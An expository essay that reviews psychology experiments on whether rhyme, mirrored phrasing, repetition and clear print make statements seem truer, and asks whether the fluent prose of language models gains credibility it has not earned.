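# Memorable phrasing and unearned credibility in the output of language models

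## When is credibility that comes from phrasing unearned?

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how it reads. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that repetition, clear print and rhyme can each make a statement seem truer without changing what it asserts. This matters more now that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT produce polished sentences on almost any subject at almost no cost. Readers may believe those sentences partly because they are polished.

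"Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies" both claim that shared trouble brings opponents together. When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, gave students sayings in rhyming and non-rhyming versions, the students rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. Since the two versions have the same content, the higher ratings would be justified only if rhyme were a sign of something else that goes with truth. A rhyming proverb may have lasted because generations of people found it right, but it may equally have lasted because it was easy to remember. And "foes" rhymes with "woes" by an accident of English sounds, which has no bearing on what enemies do in hard times.

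Unearned credibility is belief in a claim that comes from the claim's wording, when claims worded that way are no more likely to be true than others. If they are more likely to be true, the extra belief is earned. An aphorism is a short, self-contained general statement phrased to be quotable. A truth rating is a reader's score for how true or accurate a statement seems, usually on a scale of 6 to 10 points. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh used a nine-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate."

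A claim can gain unearned credibility even if it is true, or if it is too vague to check, as aphorisms usually are. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask what would make "Woes unite foes" true, such as whether every bad feeling counts as a woe and whether a ceasefire alone counts as uniting. We can compare the saying with a non-rhyming paraphrase without answering these questions. Both versions make the same claim and are equally likely to be true, so a reader who believes one more than the other is responding to something other than the claim.

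### Clarity, memorability and credibility

Readers easily confuse the clarity, memorability and credibility of a well-phrased sentence. A sentence is clear if the reader grasps the claim, memorable if the reader can recall it later, and credible if the reader believes it. It can easily have one of these qualities without another. Anyone can understand the statement that the moon is made of cheese and still reject it, and many people can recite an advertising slogan from childhood that they never believed.

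The students in McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's experiment rated clarity separately, and found the rhyming and plain versions equally easy to understand. So their greater belief in the rhyming versions did not come from understanding the claims better, at least as far as they could tell.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh discuss a line the lawyer Johnnie Cochran used to defend O.J. Simpson at his murder trial: if the gloves don't fit, you must acquit. Journalists had mostly credited the rhyme with making the line memorable to the jurors. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh argue that it also made the line more convincing when the jurors heard it, and drew attention away from its weak reasoning, which ignored the jury's duty to consider all the evidence and not only the gloves. Nobody measured what the jurors believed, so the case illustrates the difference between being memorable and being convincing but doesn't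 show how large either effect was.

Clarity seems more likely than the other two to lead readers to the truth, because a reader who understands a claim can check it against what she knows and find mistakes in it. If clear writing makes a claim more believable by letting the reader follow a sound argument for it, the added credibility is earned.

### When ease is fair evidence

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five questions that people usually ask of a claim: whether others believe it, whether it fits with other things they know, whether it is internally consistent, whether there is evidence for it and whether the source is credible. People can answer each question slowly, by looking for relevant facts, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to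 process. Relying on fluency is not always an error. People hear common beliefs more often than eccentric ones, so common beliefs feel familiar. A claim that conflicts with what a reader knows slows her down, and a story that contradicts itself is hard to follow.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that fluency is a valid cue to truth. They concentrate on repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements true, whether or not they were actually true. Suppose a person has met 100 statements before, 90 of them true, and judges them only by how easy they are to process. At the 60% rate, she accepts 54 of the 90 true statements and rejects 4 of the 10 false ones, which makes 58 correct judgments, compared with 50 from tossing a coin. The advantage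 disappears if only half of the statements are true, and if all of them are false she gets only 40 right.

The argument depends on how much of what people hear and read is true. Reber and Unkelbach think most of it is, because speakers mostly say what they believe and checks of encyclopedias find few errors. But the argument also assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. If so, a person can infer from ease that she has probably met a statement before, but ease doesn't help her tell which of the statements she has met are true.

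How strongly ease supports a statement therefore depends on the comparison. Reber and Unkelbach report a reviewer's calculation that starts from all possible statements, of which perhaps one in a thousand is true. If a third of the true statements feel easy, and only one in a thousand of the false ones does, then a statement that feels easy has about a one in four chance of being true. That is 250 times the starting chance, but the statement is still more likely to be false than true. A reader would be justified in believing it somewhat more, but not fully.

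This reasoning does not readily apply to rhyme. How often a person encounters a statement depends on what other people assert, and other people know some of the facts. Defending rhyme as a sign of truth would require a similar reason to think that rhyming statements are true more often than plain ones, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

In the experiments of *Truth feels easy*, which had a total of 712 participants, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but this difference did not appear when they didn't know whether the statements were true. This ease reflects what the reader already knows, so it can't help her judge claims about unfamiliar subjects, where she most needs a cue.

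When people wrongly trust a statement because it is easy to process, they have mistaken the source of that ease. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people watched a recording of a group discussion and then estimated how many others shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%, and those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72%, which is reasonable because three people are better evidence of a common view than one. But those who heard a single speaker repeat the opinion three times estimated 67%. Repetition had made the opinion familiar, and they mistook the familiarity for agreement. In the *Peer Review File* of a recent meta-analysis of repetition and belief, a referee objects to a draft that seemed to treat every inference from fluency to truth as a misattribution. The referee writes that fluency does go along with coherence and consensus,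 and that people go wrong when they treat incidental fluency, such as that of a legible font, as if it had the same source.

Good prose can also be evidence that its author knows the subject. A person normally has to know a difficult subject, and have spent time on it, to explain it in well-ordered sentences with correctly used technical terms. The inference is weak, because people who know little can sometimes write this way too, but it has a real basis in the effort such writing takes. Whether it holds for a chat model depends on how the model comes to write well.

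### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model on text from the web, books and computer code, often more than five trillion tokens, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model gets most of its factual knowledge and command of language from this stage. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives one the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was." The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and eventually calendar facts like those on web pages.

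Developers next fine-tune the model on examples by collecting questions with good answers and training it to predict those answers, using the same method as before. After this, the model replies in the form of an answer. When Lambert gives the same opening to a model that has also gone through the later stages, it names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

In preference training, which comes next, a rater sees two responses to one question and picks the better one. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert shows a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The preferred explanation is that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the rejected one is that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff." The preferred explanation is both more informative and better written, and the rater's choice does not record which of these qualities led to it.

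Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to predict how highly a response would rate. The chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that stops it from changing too much. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly. The score is an estimate of what people want and can differ from it. In his textbook, Lambert describes preference training as "largely about style of language," together with preferences that are hard to quantify, though he rejects the view that everything after pretraining is style. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, where good phrasing doesn't improve the score of a wrong answer.

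The raters can also be language models. A model used to grade or compare responses is called a model judge, and much of the feedback in current training comes from models. Researchers also use judges to evaluate finished systems, and can tell them what to look at. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to score two responses from 1 to 5 on how they read and to ignore their accuracy. Without such an instruction, wording and content can both affect the grade. Whether training on ratings from people or models pushes models toward quotable prose is a question for experiment.

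### Prose without the effort

For a person, a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject takes more work than one on a familiar subject, and usually comes out worse. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token in either case. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, draws the conclusion that a model's fluency is an "honest non-signal." It is honest because the model really is fluent, and a non-signal because the fluency does not indicate the organized knowledge that it would indicate in a person. (Maynard wrote the paper with AI, as Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, points out.)

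Maynard argues that people discount an advertiser's superlatives because they can see that the superlatives took little effort and that the advertiser wants their money. They may not discount a model's explanation in the same way, because it looks carefully made and the model has no visible stake in being believed. This is a hypothesis, and Maynard offers no experiment of his own to support it. He also allows that readers may learn to adjust, as they did with advertising. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment that gives this possibility some support. People who had practiced on easy-to-read falsehoods and hard-to-read truths later judged hard-to-read statements truer than easy ones.

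The hypothesis also depends on a model's prose staying fluent when the model lacks knowledge of its subject. If the prose became clumsy, readers could take that as a sign that the model knew less. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models in many languages and found that models that translated competently into widely used languages did little better than chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and tended to accept faulty ones. These models could write fluently without being able to judge grammar reliably, but a lack of factual knowledge might affect fluency differently.

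Scientific writing provides evidence from ordinary use. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before publication, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate where a language model had helped. They scored the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a model's help, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

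This is what one would expect if polished prose no longer took effort, but other explanations remain. Scientists chose whether to use a model, and those with weaker papers may have relied on it more. Referees may have recognized the style and marked papers down for it. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, and the data predate the current generation of models. Complexity differs from fluency too, since long words and long sentences make a text harder to read. The study provides evidence about prose as a sign of the writer's command of a subject, but little evidence about whether easily read sentences are true.

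An essay in Scientific American makes the stronger claim that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place." The argument from effort does not depend on this claim, because even if a model were right nearly all the time, its polish would still not help readers identify its wrong answers.

A reader has good reason to believe a model's next answer if the model has correctly answered 95 out of 100 questions of the same kind. That record includes clumsy answers as well as elegant ones. Elegance would justify extra trust only if the elegant answers were right more often, say 97 times in 100 against 93 for the rest.

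## Do rhyming and mirrored sayings seem truer than plain ones?

The main evidence that rhyme makes a saying seem truer comes from a small experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh. They collected 50 rhyming sayings from dictionaries of aphorisms and proverbs, choosing ones they had never heard that describe human behavior or give advice about it. They wrote two plain versions of each by replacing one of the rhyming words with a close synonym. For example, "Life is mostly strife" became "Living is mostly strife" and "Life is mostly struggle". An original and either of its plain versions form a matched pair, meaning they make the same claim in different words.

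To check that the pairs matched, the researchers showed them to 20 students at Lafayette College. They kept the 30 sayings for which every student said they could not remember seeing or hearing the original and saw no difference in meaning between the versions. The sayings had to be unfamiliar because people tend to believe sayings they already know. In unpublished work, McGlone and a colleague had found that students rated "Opposites attract" as more accurate than longer, new sentences that made the same claim.

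Sixty other students then read one version of each of the 30 sayings, 10 rhyming and 20 plain. The researchers told them that the study was about the psychological theories implied by English aphorisms. The students rated how easy each saying was to understand and how accurately it described human behavior.

The rhyming sayings averaged 6.38 for accuracy, compared with 5.15 for versions with the first rhyming word replaced and 5.33 for versions with the second replaced. All three were about equally easy to understand, with averages of 7.06, 6.83 and 7.11. At the end, the researchers asked whether rhyming aphorisms describe human behavior more accurately than non-rhyming ones. All 60 students answered no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

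Psychologists call this finding the rhyme-as-reason effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh explain it by people's habit of treating a statement's beauty as a sign of its truth, which they named the Keats heuristic after the poet's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty." On their account, the students followed this habit without knowing it. The unanimous "no" fits this account but doesn't prove it. A student could believe that rhyming sayings are no more accurate in general and still sense that "A fault confessed is half redressed" is a real proverb, while "A fault confessed is half atoned" is an altered one. She might then trust the real proverb because earlier generations had kept it.

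McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested whether the gap could be due to chance in which students took part, and separately whether it could be due to chance in which sayings they used. The gap was statistically significant across students. Across sayings, the comparison between rhyming and plain versions gave a test value of 3.91, which they reported as significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold for a test of that size is about 4.01, so the result falls just short. A broader test for any difference among the three versions was significant. With only 30 sayings, the experiment gives moderate evidence that the effect would appear with a new set.

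### Does any change of wording lower the rating?

An old saying has usually settled into its best form, so replacing any word might make it worse. The lower ratings could therefore have nothing to do with rhyme. In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also replaced a word in sayings that had never rhymed. "Fools live poor to die rich," for example, became "Fools live poor to die wealthy." If any replacement lowers a saying's rating, the ratings of these sayings should have fallen too.

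In an experiment described by Tonković and Marković (2025) in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, replacing a word in a saying lowered its truth ratings only where the change removed a rhyme. Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*, a summary for marketers, gives the number of participants as 100. Tonković and Marković later repeated the experiment in Croatian.

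Some participants in the 2000 experiment were warned that a sentence can seem poetic without being accurate, or the reverse, and were told to judge what each saying claimed and disregard its poetic qualities. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh report that this warning "attenuated" the advantage of rhyme, while Tonković and Marković say the advantage disappeared in the warned group. These descriptions can both be right if the remaining gap was too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. According to a Colby College blog post, warned participants also rated the rhyming sayings markedly lower than other participants did, which suggests that the warning removed a boost that rhyme had given those sayings.

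Tonković and Marković knew of only three earlier papers that had directly tested whether rhyme affects how true or credible a statement seems, two of them by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct replication, although it used a new language and new sayings. They took 50 little-known Croatian sayings, 23 that rhyme and 27 that don't, and made a second version of each by replacing one or two words. A separate group of 70 students had rated the rhyming and non-rhyming sayings as about equally unfamiliar. In the main experiment, 153 people aged 18 to 25 rated all 50 sayings online from 1 to 7, half in the original form and half reworded.

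With the ordinary instruction, the rhyming sayings had an average rating of 5.28 in their original form and 5.04 when reworded. The non-rhyming sayings averaged 4.96 in both forms. The main pattern from 2000 therefore appeared again, and rewording did not lower ratings in general. But the gap was only 0.24 points, and the statistical interaction that separates the effect of removing rhyme from that of rewording in general accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

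These figures also show why researchers need matched pairs. The original rhyming sayings scored 0.32 points higher than the original non-rhyming ones, but rhyme may not account for the whole gap. The rhyming sayings still scored 0.08 points higher after losing their rhymes, perhaps because they happen to make somewhat more plausible claims.

The effect of the warning was less clear than in 2000. Among people who had read an extra sentence in bold asking them to attend only to the meaning, the rhyming sayings averaged 5.19 and their reworded versions 5.10, a gap of 0.09 points compared with 0.24 without the warning. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so Tonković and Marković conclude that the effect of rhyme persists when people attend to content. However, a study of this size could easily miss a real difference between such small gaps, and the results are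 also compatible with the warning removing more than half of the effect.

Tonković and Marković give reasons why the warning, even if it did fail in their study, might have worked better in 2000. Their version was a single sentence that didn't explain that a saying can be poetic without being accurate. Their participants read it alone at home, while in 2000 an experimenter read the instructions aloud to psychology students taking part as coursework. Tonković and Marković also acknowledge that the effect may be harder to remove than the original experiment suggested.

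### Mirrored sayings

"All for one, one for all" repeats its key words in reverse order (A-B-B-A), a figure called antimetabole. Keats's line about beauty and truth is another example. Antimetabole is a useful second case because it depends on word order and doesn't need rhyme.

Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues ran four experiments on mirrored sayings, with 797 participants in total, in *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*. The lead author describes the procedure in *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all" are perceived as more accurate* (2022). The researchers removed the mirroring by replacing some of the repeated words, so that "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" ended with "it's more critical to be kind." They kept only pairs of original and reworded sayings that people in a pilot study found unfamiliar and judged to have the same meaning.

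In Study 1, 200 Americans rated the accuracy of statements from 18 pairs on a nine-point scale. The mirrored statements averaged 6.28 and the reworded ones 6.08. In Study 2, 206 new participants rated statements from 25 pairs on a seven-point scale. The mirrored statements averaged 5.04 and the reworded ones 5.00, which was not a reliable difference.

The researchers suspected that the two versions had been too alike, so for Study 3 they rewrote half of each statement. The plain version of "Little things make perfection, but perfection is no little thing" now began "Small details make flawless results." With 205 participants and 30 pairs, the mirrored statements again scored higher, at 4.76 against 4.69. The difference was statistically reliable, but it was no larger than in Study 1 despite the heavier rewriting.

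In Study 4, 186 students at the University of Waterloo rated statements from 37 pairs in a laboratory while a computer timed their answers. The mirrored statements averaged 4.85 and the reworded ones 4.71. Students also answered about 11% faster for the mirrored statements, and the researchers' analysis found that this speed partly accounted for the higher ratings. The researchers treat speed as a measure of how easily people processed a statement, but it could also reflect agreement, if people need less time to endorse a claim than to doubt it. The results did not change when the researchers controlled for how common the key words were.

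When asked, most participants said that poetic language does not make a statement more accurate. The answer had been unanimous in 1999 but was not this time, so a few people may openly believe that poetic language does make a statement more accurate.

### How large are these effects?

The experiments used different scales, so their gaps in points are not directly comparable. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average, puts them on a common scale. In Study 1 of Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, the gap of 0.20 points and the standard deviation of 2.21 give an effect of 0.09. The same calculation gives about 0.02 for Study 2, 0.04 for Study 3 and 0.08 for Study 4. All four are below 0.2, which psychologists commonly call a small effect.

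An effect of 0.09 would be too small to notice in any single judgment. If we drew one rating of a mirrored statement and one of a reworded statement at random from Study 1, the mirrored statement would have the higher score 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording made no difference. This assumes the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The finding is statistically reliable because about 200 people each rated many statements, enough to detect a very small average difference.

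In their 1999 experiment, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found a gap of 1.14 points between the ratings of the rhyming sayings and the average for the two plain versions, but they report no standard deviations. If their ratings varied as much as those in Study 1, which also used a nine-point scale, the gap would be about 0.5 standard deviations, nearly six times the effect in Study 1.

The Croatian experiment seems to fall in between, since its gap of 0.24 is about 0.3 of its standard deviations (0.74 and 0.84). But those standard deviations describe how much people's average scores differed, while the larger ones reported by Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues appear to describe single ratings. Averages vary less than single ratings, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the same gap look bigger.

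The table gives each gap as a share of the distance between the scale's lowest and highest points, which is safer. It does so on the assumption that Study 4 used the same seven-point scale as the two studies before it.

| Experiment | Scale | Original | Reworded | Gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999 | 1–9 | 6.38 | 5.24 | 1.14 | 14% |
| Rhyme, Tonković and Marković, no warning | 1–7 | 5.28 | 5.04 | 0.24 | 4% |
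| Rhyme, Tonković and Marković, with warning | 1–7 | 5.19 | 5.10 | 0.09 | 1.5% |
| Mirrored, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, Study 1 | 1–9 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| Mirrored, Study 2 | 1–7 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| Mirrored, Study 3 | 1–7 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 | 1.2% |
| Mirrored, Study 4 | 1–7 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 | 2.3% |

The 1999 experiment found a much larger effect than the rest. This may be partly because rhyme is more powerful than antimetabole, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Croatian experiment also tested rhyme and found an effect less than a third as large. English rhymes might matter more than Croatian ones, or the English synonyms might have been worse. The first experiment on a subject also often overestimates the effect. A small experiment has to find a large gap to reach statistical significance, so those that succeed tend to be the ones in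 which chance enlarged the gap.

Another reason for caution is that the 1999 estimate of a 1.14-point gap is imprecise. The test across students produced a value of only 7.54, which is low for an average gap that large among 60 people. The students must have differed widely in how much rhyme affected them, and some probably rated the plain versions higher. For unfamiliar sayings like these, a typical effect of a few percent of the scale is more plausible than one of 14%.

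Popular accounts disagree about the size of the 1999 effect. SciTechDaily reports that people judged the rhyming sayings to be 22% more accurate. That figure comes from dividing 6.38 by 5.24, but it depends on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1. If the students had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 8, the difference would have been 27%. In The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, the psychologist Jessica Love calls the effect about as small as it could be while still being reliable. This fairly describes the borderline statistical test, but the gap between the ratings was large.

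### What else changes with the synonym?

The higher ratings show unearned credibility only if the two versions make the same claim. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh print all of their sayings, and some of the pairs differ in meaning. In one original, a person who cheats during play "will deceive you the rest of the day," but a plain version changes this to "the rest of the time." The plain version makes a much stronger claim, so a reader would be right to find it less accurate. "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency," although having had enough of something is different from being smug about it. In another original, a man who wants to "win" the daughter must begin with the mother, but in one plain version he only wants to "court" her.

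Other replacements keep the meaning but sound unnatural. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners," and "Little strokes will tumble great oaks" became "Little chops will tumble great oaks." Readers can understand both new sentences and still find them odd, so the plain versions may have lost points for sounding odd even though they scored equally for ease of understanding. The researchers did not collect ratings of how natural each version sounded, which would have addressed this.

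The check for familiarity may also be flawed. One of the 30 sayings, "Ninety percent of inspiration is perspiration," closely resembles a famous remark about genius attributed to Thomas Edison. Students who half remembered that remark had a reason other than rhyme to prefer the original rhyming version.

Some evidence suggests that awkward synonyms are not the full explanation. Each rhyming saying had two plain versions, with different words replaced, and ratings fell by about the same amount for both sets. It would be something of a coincidence if unsuitable synonyms did such similar damage in each set, whereas both sets had lost the rhyme. The sayings that never rhymed are stronger evidence, because replacing words in them did not lower their ratings in either language.

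But the non-rhyming sayings are an imperfect comparison. To remove a rhyme, a researcher has to replace one of the rhyming words, even if it has no good synonym, whereas in a non-rhyming saying she can replace whichever word has the best one. One Croatian saying is that where there is will, even bad things improve. The reworded version replaces the ordinary word for "will" with the loanword *motivacija*, which sounds modern in an old proverb. Another rewording changes "no assembly without agreement" to "no harmony without agreement," which is nearly true by definition and might well raise the rating. Such errors can therefore raise or lower ratings, and only a check of each pair could establish their total effect.

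Even a perfect synonym does not turn a rhyming proverb into ordinary prose. Rhyming proverbs often also have a regular rhythm and very few words, and removing only the rhyme leaves those features in place, so "Woes unite enemies" still sounds like a proverb, though a flawed one.

Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015), in *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, separated rhyme from brevity and meter in 30 unfamiliar German proverbs. They used four versions of each: the original, one without its rhyme, one without its brevity and meter, and a plain one without any of the three. Their English example is "East or West, home is best," which becomes "North or South, home is best" without the rhyme and "Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best" in the plain version.

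Twenty people saw the four versions of each proverb side by side and chose the one they would use to persuade someone to follow its advice. The reported odds imply that people chose the original about 50% of the time, the fully plain version about 26%, and the version with rhyme alone about 17%. They chose the version that kept its brevity and meter but lost its rhyme only about 7% of the time, much less often than the plain version.

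McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's experiments on rhyme replaced a word in each proverb with a synonym, which removes only the rhyme. People in the German experiment preferred the original proverb to a version altered in this way by about seven to one, but to plain prose by only two to one. If truth ratings follow the same pattern, the synonym method overstates a rhyming proverb's advantage over an ordinary sentence. The advantage would still exist, but part of the measured gap would arise because people rate the altered proverb as less true than an ordinary sentence.

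The comparison has limits. Choosing a line to persuade somebody else is different from believing it, and people who see four versions together can notice features they would miss in a single sentence. Menninghaus and colleagues ran a pilot study that showed the proverbs one at a time and asked how persuasive they were, but the results were inconclusive. Twenty people is also a small sample.

Another group of 20 rated how easy the versions were to understand, and found the fully plain ones the easiest. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the original and the version that lacked only its rhyme. That comparison corresponds to the 1999 experiment, in which rhyme also made no difference to understanding, so the German study and the 1999 experiment conflict less than Menninghaus and colleagues believe.

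Rewriting a whole proverb in plain prose can change what it claims, because proverbs leave out qualifications that ordinary prose includes. Menninghaus and colleagues sometimes added words such as "often" or "in most cases" to make a proverb longer. The proverb that where there is money and property there is no courage became the claim that owning a lot of money and property often makes people averse to risk, which is weaker and so more likely to be true. Another proverb, to the effect that innovation makes things more expensive, became the stronger claim that product innovations *always* come with price increases. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a later study that reused these proverbs, notes that the modified versions are typically one or two words longer than the originals. Replacing a single word keeps the claim more nearly constant, but it leaves a damaged proverb rather than natural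 prose. Since neither method isolates wording completely, agreement between them would be more convincing than either result alone.

### Sayings that nobody can check

These truth-rating experiments all used general statements about life. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that a reader understands "Woes unite foes" by imagining a case that fits it, such as two feuding brothers who come together to bury their mother. If nothing in her experience conflicts with the saying, she finds it plausible. But she could just as easily imagine a case that fits the opposite, such as two brothers who fall out over a funeral.

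This may be why people can accept proverbs that contradict each other. "Opposites attract" and "Birds of a feather flock together" are both regarded as wisdom. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite earlier work on this conflict, including Teigen's 1986 study of how students evaluate proverbs. Love points out a similar conflict between "All things come to those who wait" and "The early bird gets the worm." When a statement is loose enough that both it and its opposite seem right, the reader has little reason to settle on any particular rating, so the wording can influence her rating more.

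The effect might therefore be smaller for claims that readers can check against what they already know. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh expect people to judge a claim by its beauty mainly when they lack the evidence or motivation to examine it. Someone who knows the boiling point of water is unlikely to accept a wrong figure because it rhymes. These experiments can't establish how much rhyme would affect her belief in a checkable claim on a subject she knew little about.

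The vagueness of the sayings also makes the ratings hard to interpret. A student who gives "Life is mostly strife" a 7 for accuracy may believe it, or may only mean that it is a good saying. Nobody asked the students to bet on a saying, act on it or apply it to a particular case. A difference in ratings shows that the wording affected their answers, but those answers may reflect approval of the saying as well as belief in it.

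In 2013 Filkuková and Klempe compared rhyming advertising slogans with non-rhyming counterparts. According to Tonković and Marković's summary, people judged the rhyming slogans more original, easier to remember, more persuasive and more credible. This extends the effect from old sayings to advertising. But originality and memorability are real merits in a slogan, and people who like a slogan for those merits may rate it higher on everything else. Many slogans also make no definite claim, so a high credibility rating may reflect trust in the advertiser more than belief in a statement.

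## Is ease of reading the reason?

Psychologists have three main explanations for why rhyme or mirroring makes a saying seem truer. Readers may take the saying's ease of processing as a sign of truth, they may take the pleasure it gives them as a sign of truth, or they may be swayed because it is easier to process than they expected. If ease is enough, any smoothly written sentence should gain some unearned credibility, even without a rhyme or figure of speech, whereas if readers respond to beauty, only well-turned lines should.

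### What the explanations predict

In Schwarz's account of fluency, many things make a sentence easier or harder to process, including the print, the lighting, and the reader's tiredness and knowledge of the subject. They all produce much the same feeling, and the reader can't tell from the feeling alone what caused it. People hold many everyday beliefs about what ease means, and the question they are answering brings one of them to mind. A reader deciding whether she has seen a sentence before takes ease as a sign that she has. If she is deciding whether the sentence is true, she takes the same ease as a sign that it fits with what she knows. The feeling loses its influence once she traces it to something irrelevant, such as the font.

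Ease may also make readers check less. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, researchers warned people that some questions might have no correct answer, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. When the question was in a clear font, 88% answered "two" and missed that the Ark was Noah's. When the font was faint and hard to read, only 52% missed it. Readers who check less could accept a false statement without particularly feeling that it is true.

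In the Keats heuristic, pleasure makes a statement more believable, whereas in the fluency explanation, ease of processing does. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed the Keats heuristic in 1999, but a year later, in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, they suggested that rhyme makes a statement easier to process and that people mistake this ease for conviction. The two explanations are hard to separate because ease is itself pleasant. Schwarz cites recordings in which the muscle people use to smile became more active when they processed something easily. In his view, ease makes a statement seem both beautiful and true, so the two judgments can occur together even if neither causes the other.

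The third explanation, discrepancy attribution, is that people respond to ease mainly when it differs from what they expected. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue that a change in ease is more noticeable than a steady level, and more likely to signal a change in the surroundings. They describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which people read aloud real words such as "bottle" and made-up ones such as "phrawg", which looks like nonsense but sounds like "frog". Words like "phrawg" turned out to be easier than they looked. People processed them more slowly than real words, yet more often believed, wrongly, that they had already seen them in the experiment.

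The table shows what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts when ease and beauty come apart.

| Statement | Fluency | Keats heuristic | Discrepancy attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy but no more beautiful, among harder statements | Seems truer | No change | Seems truer |
| Easy but no more beautiful, among equally easy statements | Seems truer | No change | No change |
| More beautiful but no easier | No change | Seems truer | No change |

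### Clear print

Changing the color of the print makes a statement easier or harder to read without altering its words. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used this method with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". On a white screen, 229 students read 32 statements, some in highly visible colors (blue or red) and others in less visible ones (green, yellow or light blue). They judged the less visible statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the highly visible ones more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

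In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke tested whether a change in contrast mattered more than the level of contrast. As Wänke and Hansen describe the experiment, people read a series of statements in high or low contrast, then a statement whose contrast either matched the series or differed from it. They rated high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. Discrepancy attribution predicts this result, unlike the simple fluency explanation.

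Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this finding in two online experiments. They varied how many statements people read before the contrast changed, and in one condition they added a color-calibration step. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer, whether or not the contrast had just changed. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with those of published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

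People read the clearer statements faster, so the colors did make the statements easier to read. These results therefore count against both the claim that any kind of ease makes a statement seem truer and the claim that unexpected ease does. A defender of the fluency explanation could reply that people noticed the colors and discounted the ease they caused, but would also have to explain why people in the earlier experiments, who could see the colors too, did not discount it.

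### Ease of seeing and ease of grasping

The color of the print affects how easily a reader sees a statement, while the wording can affect how easily she understands it. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) argue in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* that people rely on whichever kind of ease suits the judgment they are making. Ease of understanding should therefore matter more when people judge truth, and ease of seeing should matter more when they judge beauty.

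In the first experiment, 264 participants read 28 trivia statements and then rated 56 statements, half of them new and half reworded from the ones they had read. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys." Half of the statements stood out clearly from the background and half were close to it in brightness. Some participants rated how true each statement was and others how pretty it was, on six-point scales.

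Repeating the content raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. High contrast raised the prettiness rating by a full point, and repetition made no reliable difference to it. In a second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards whether to rate its truth or its prettiness, so they had reason to attend to both content and appearance. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and prettiness ratings by 0.16, while high contrast raised them by 0.24 and 1.28 points respectively.

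Repetition affected judgments of truth more than color did, but it affected judgments of prettiness much less. If repetition were simply the stronger manipulation, it should have affected both more. The results therefore support the idea that people use the two kinds of ease differently.

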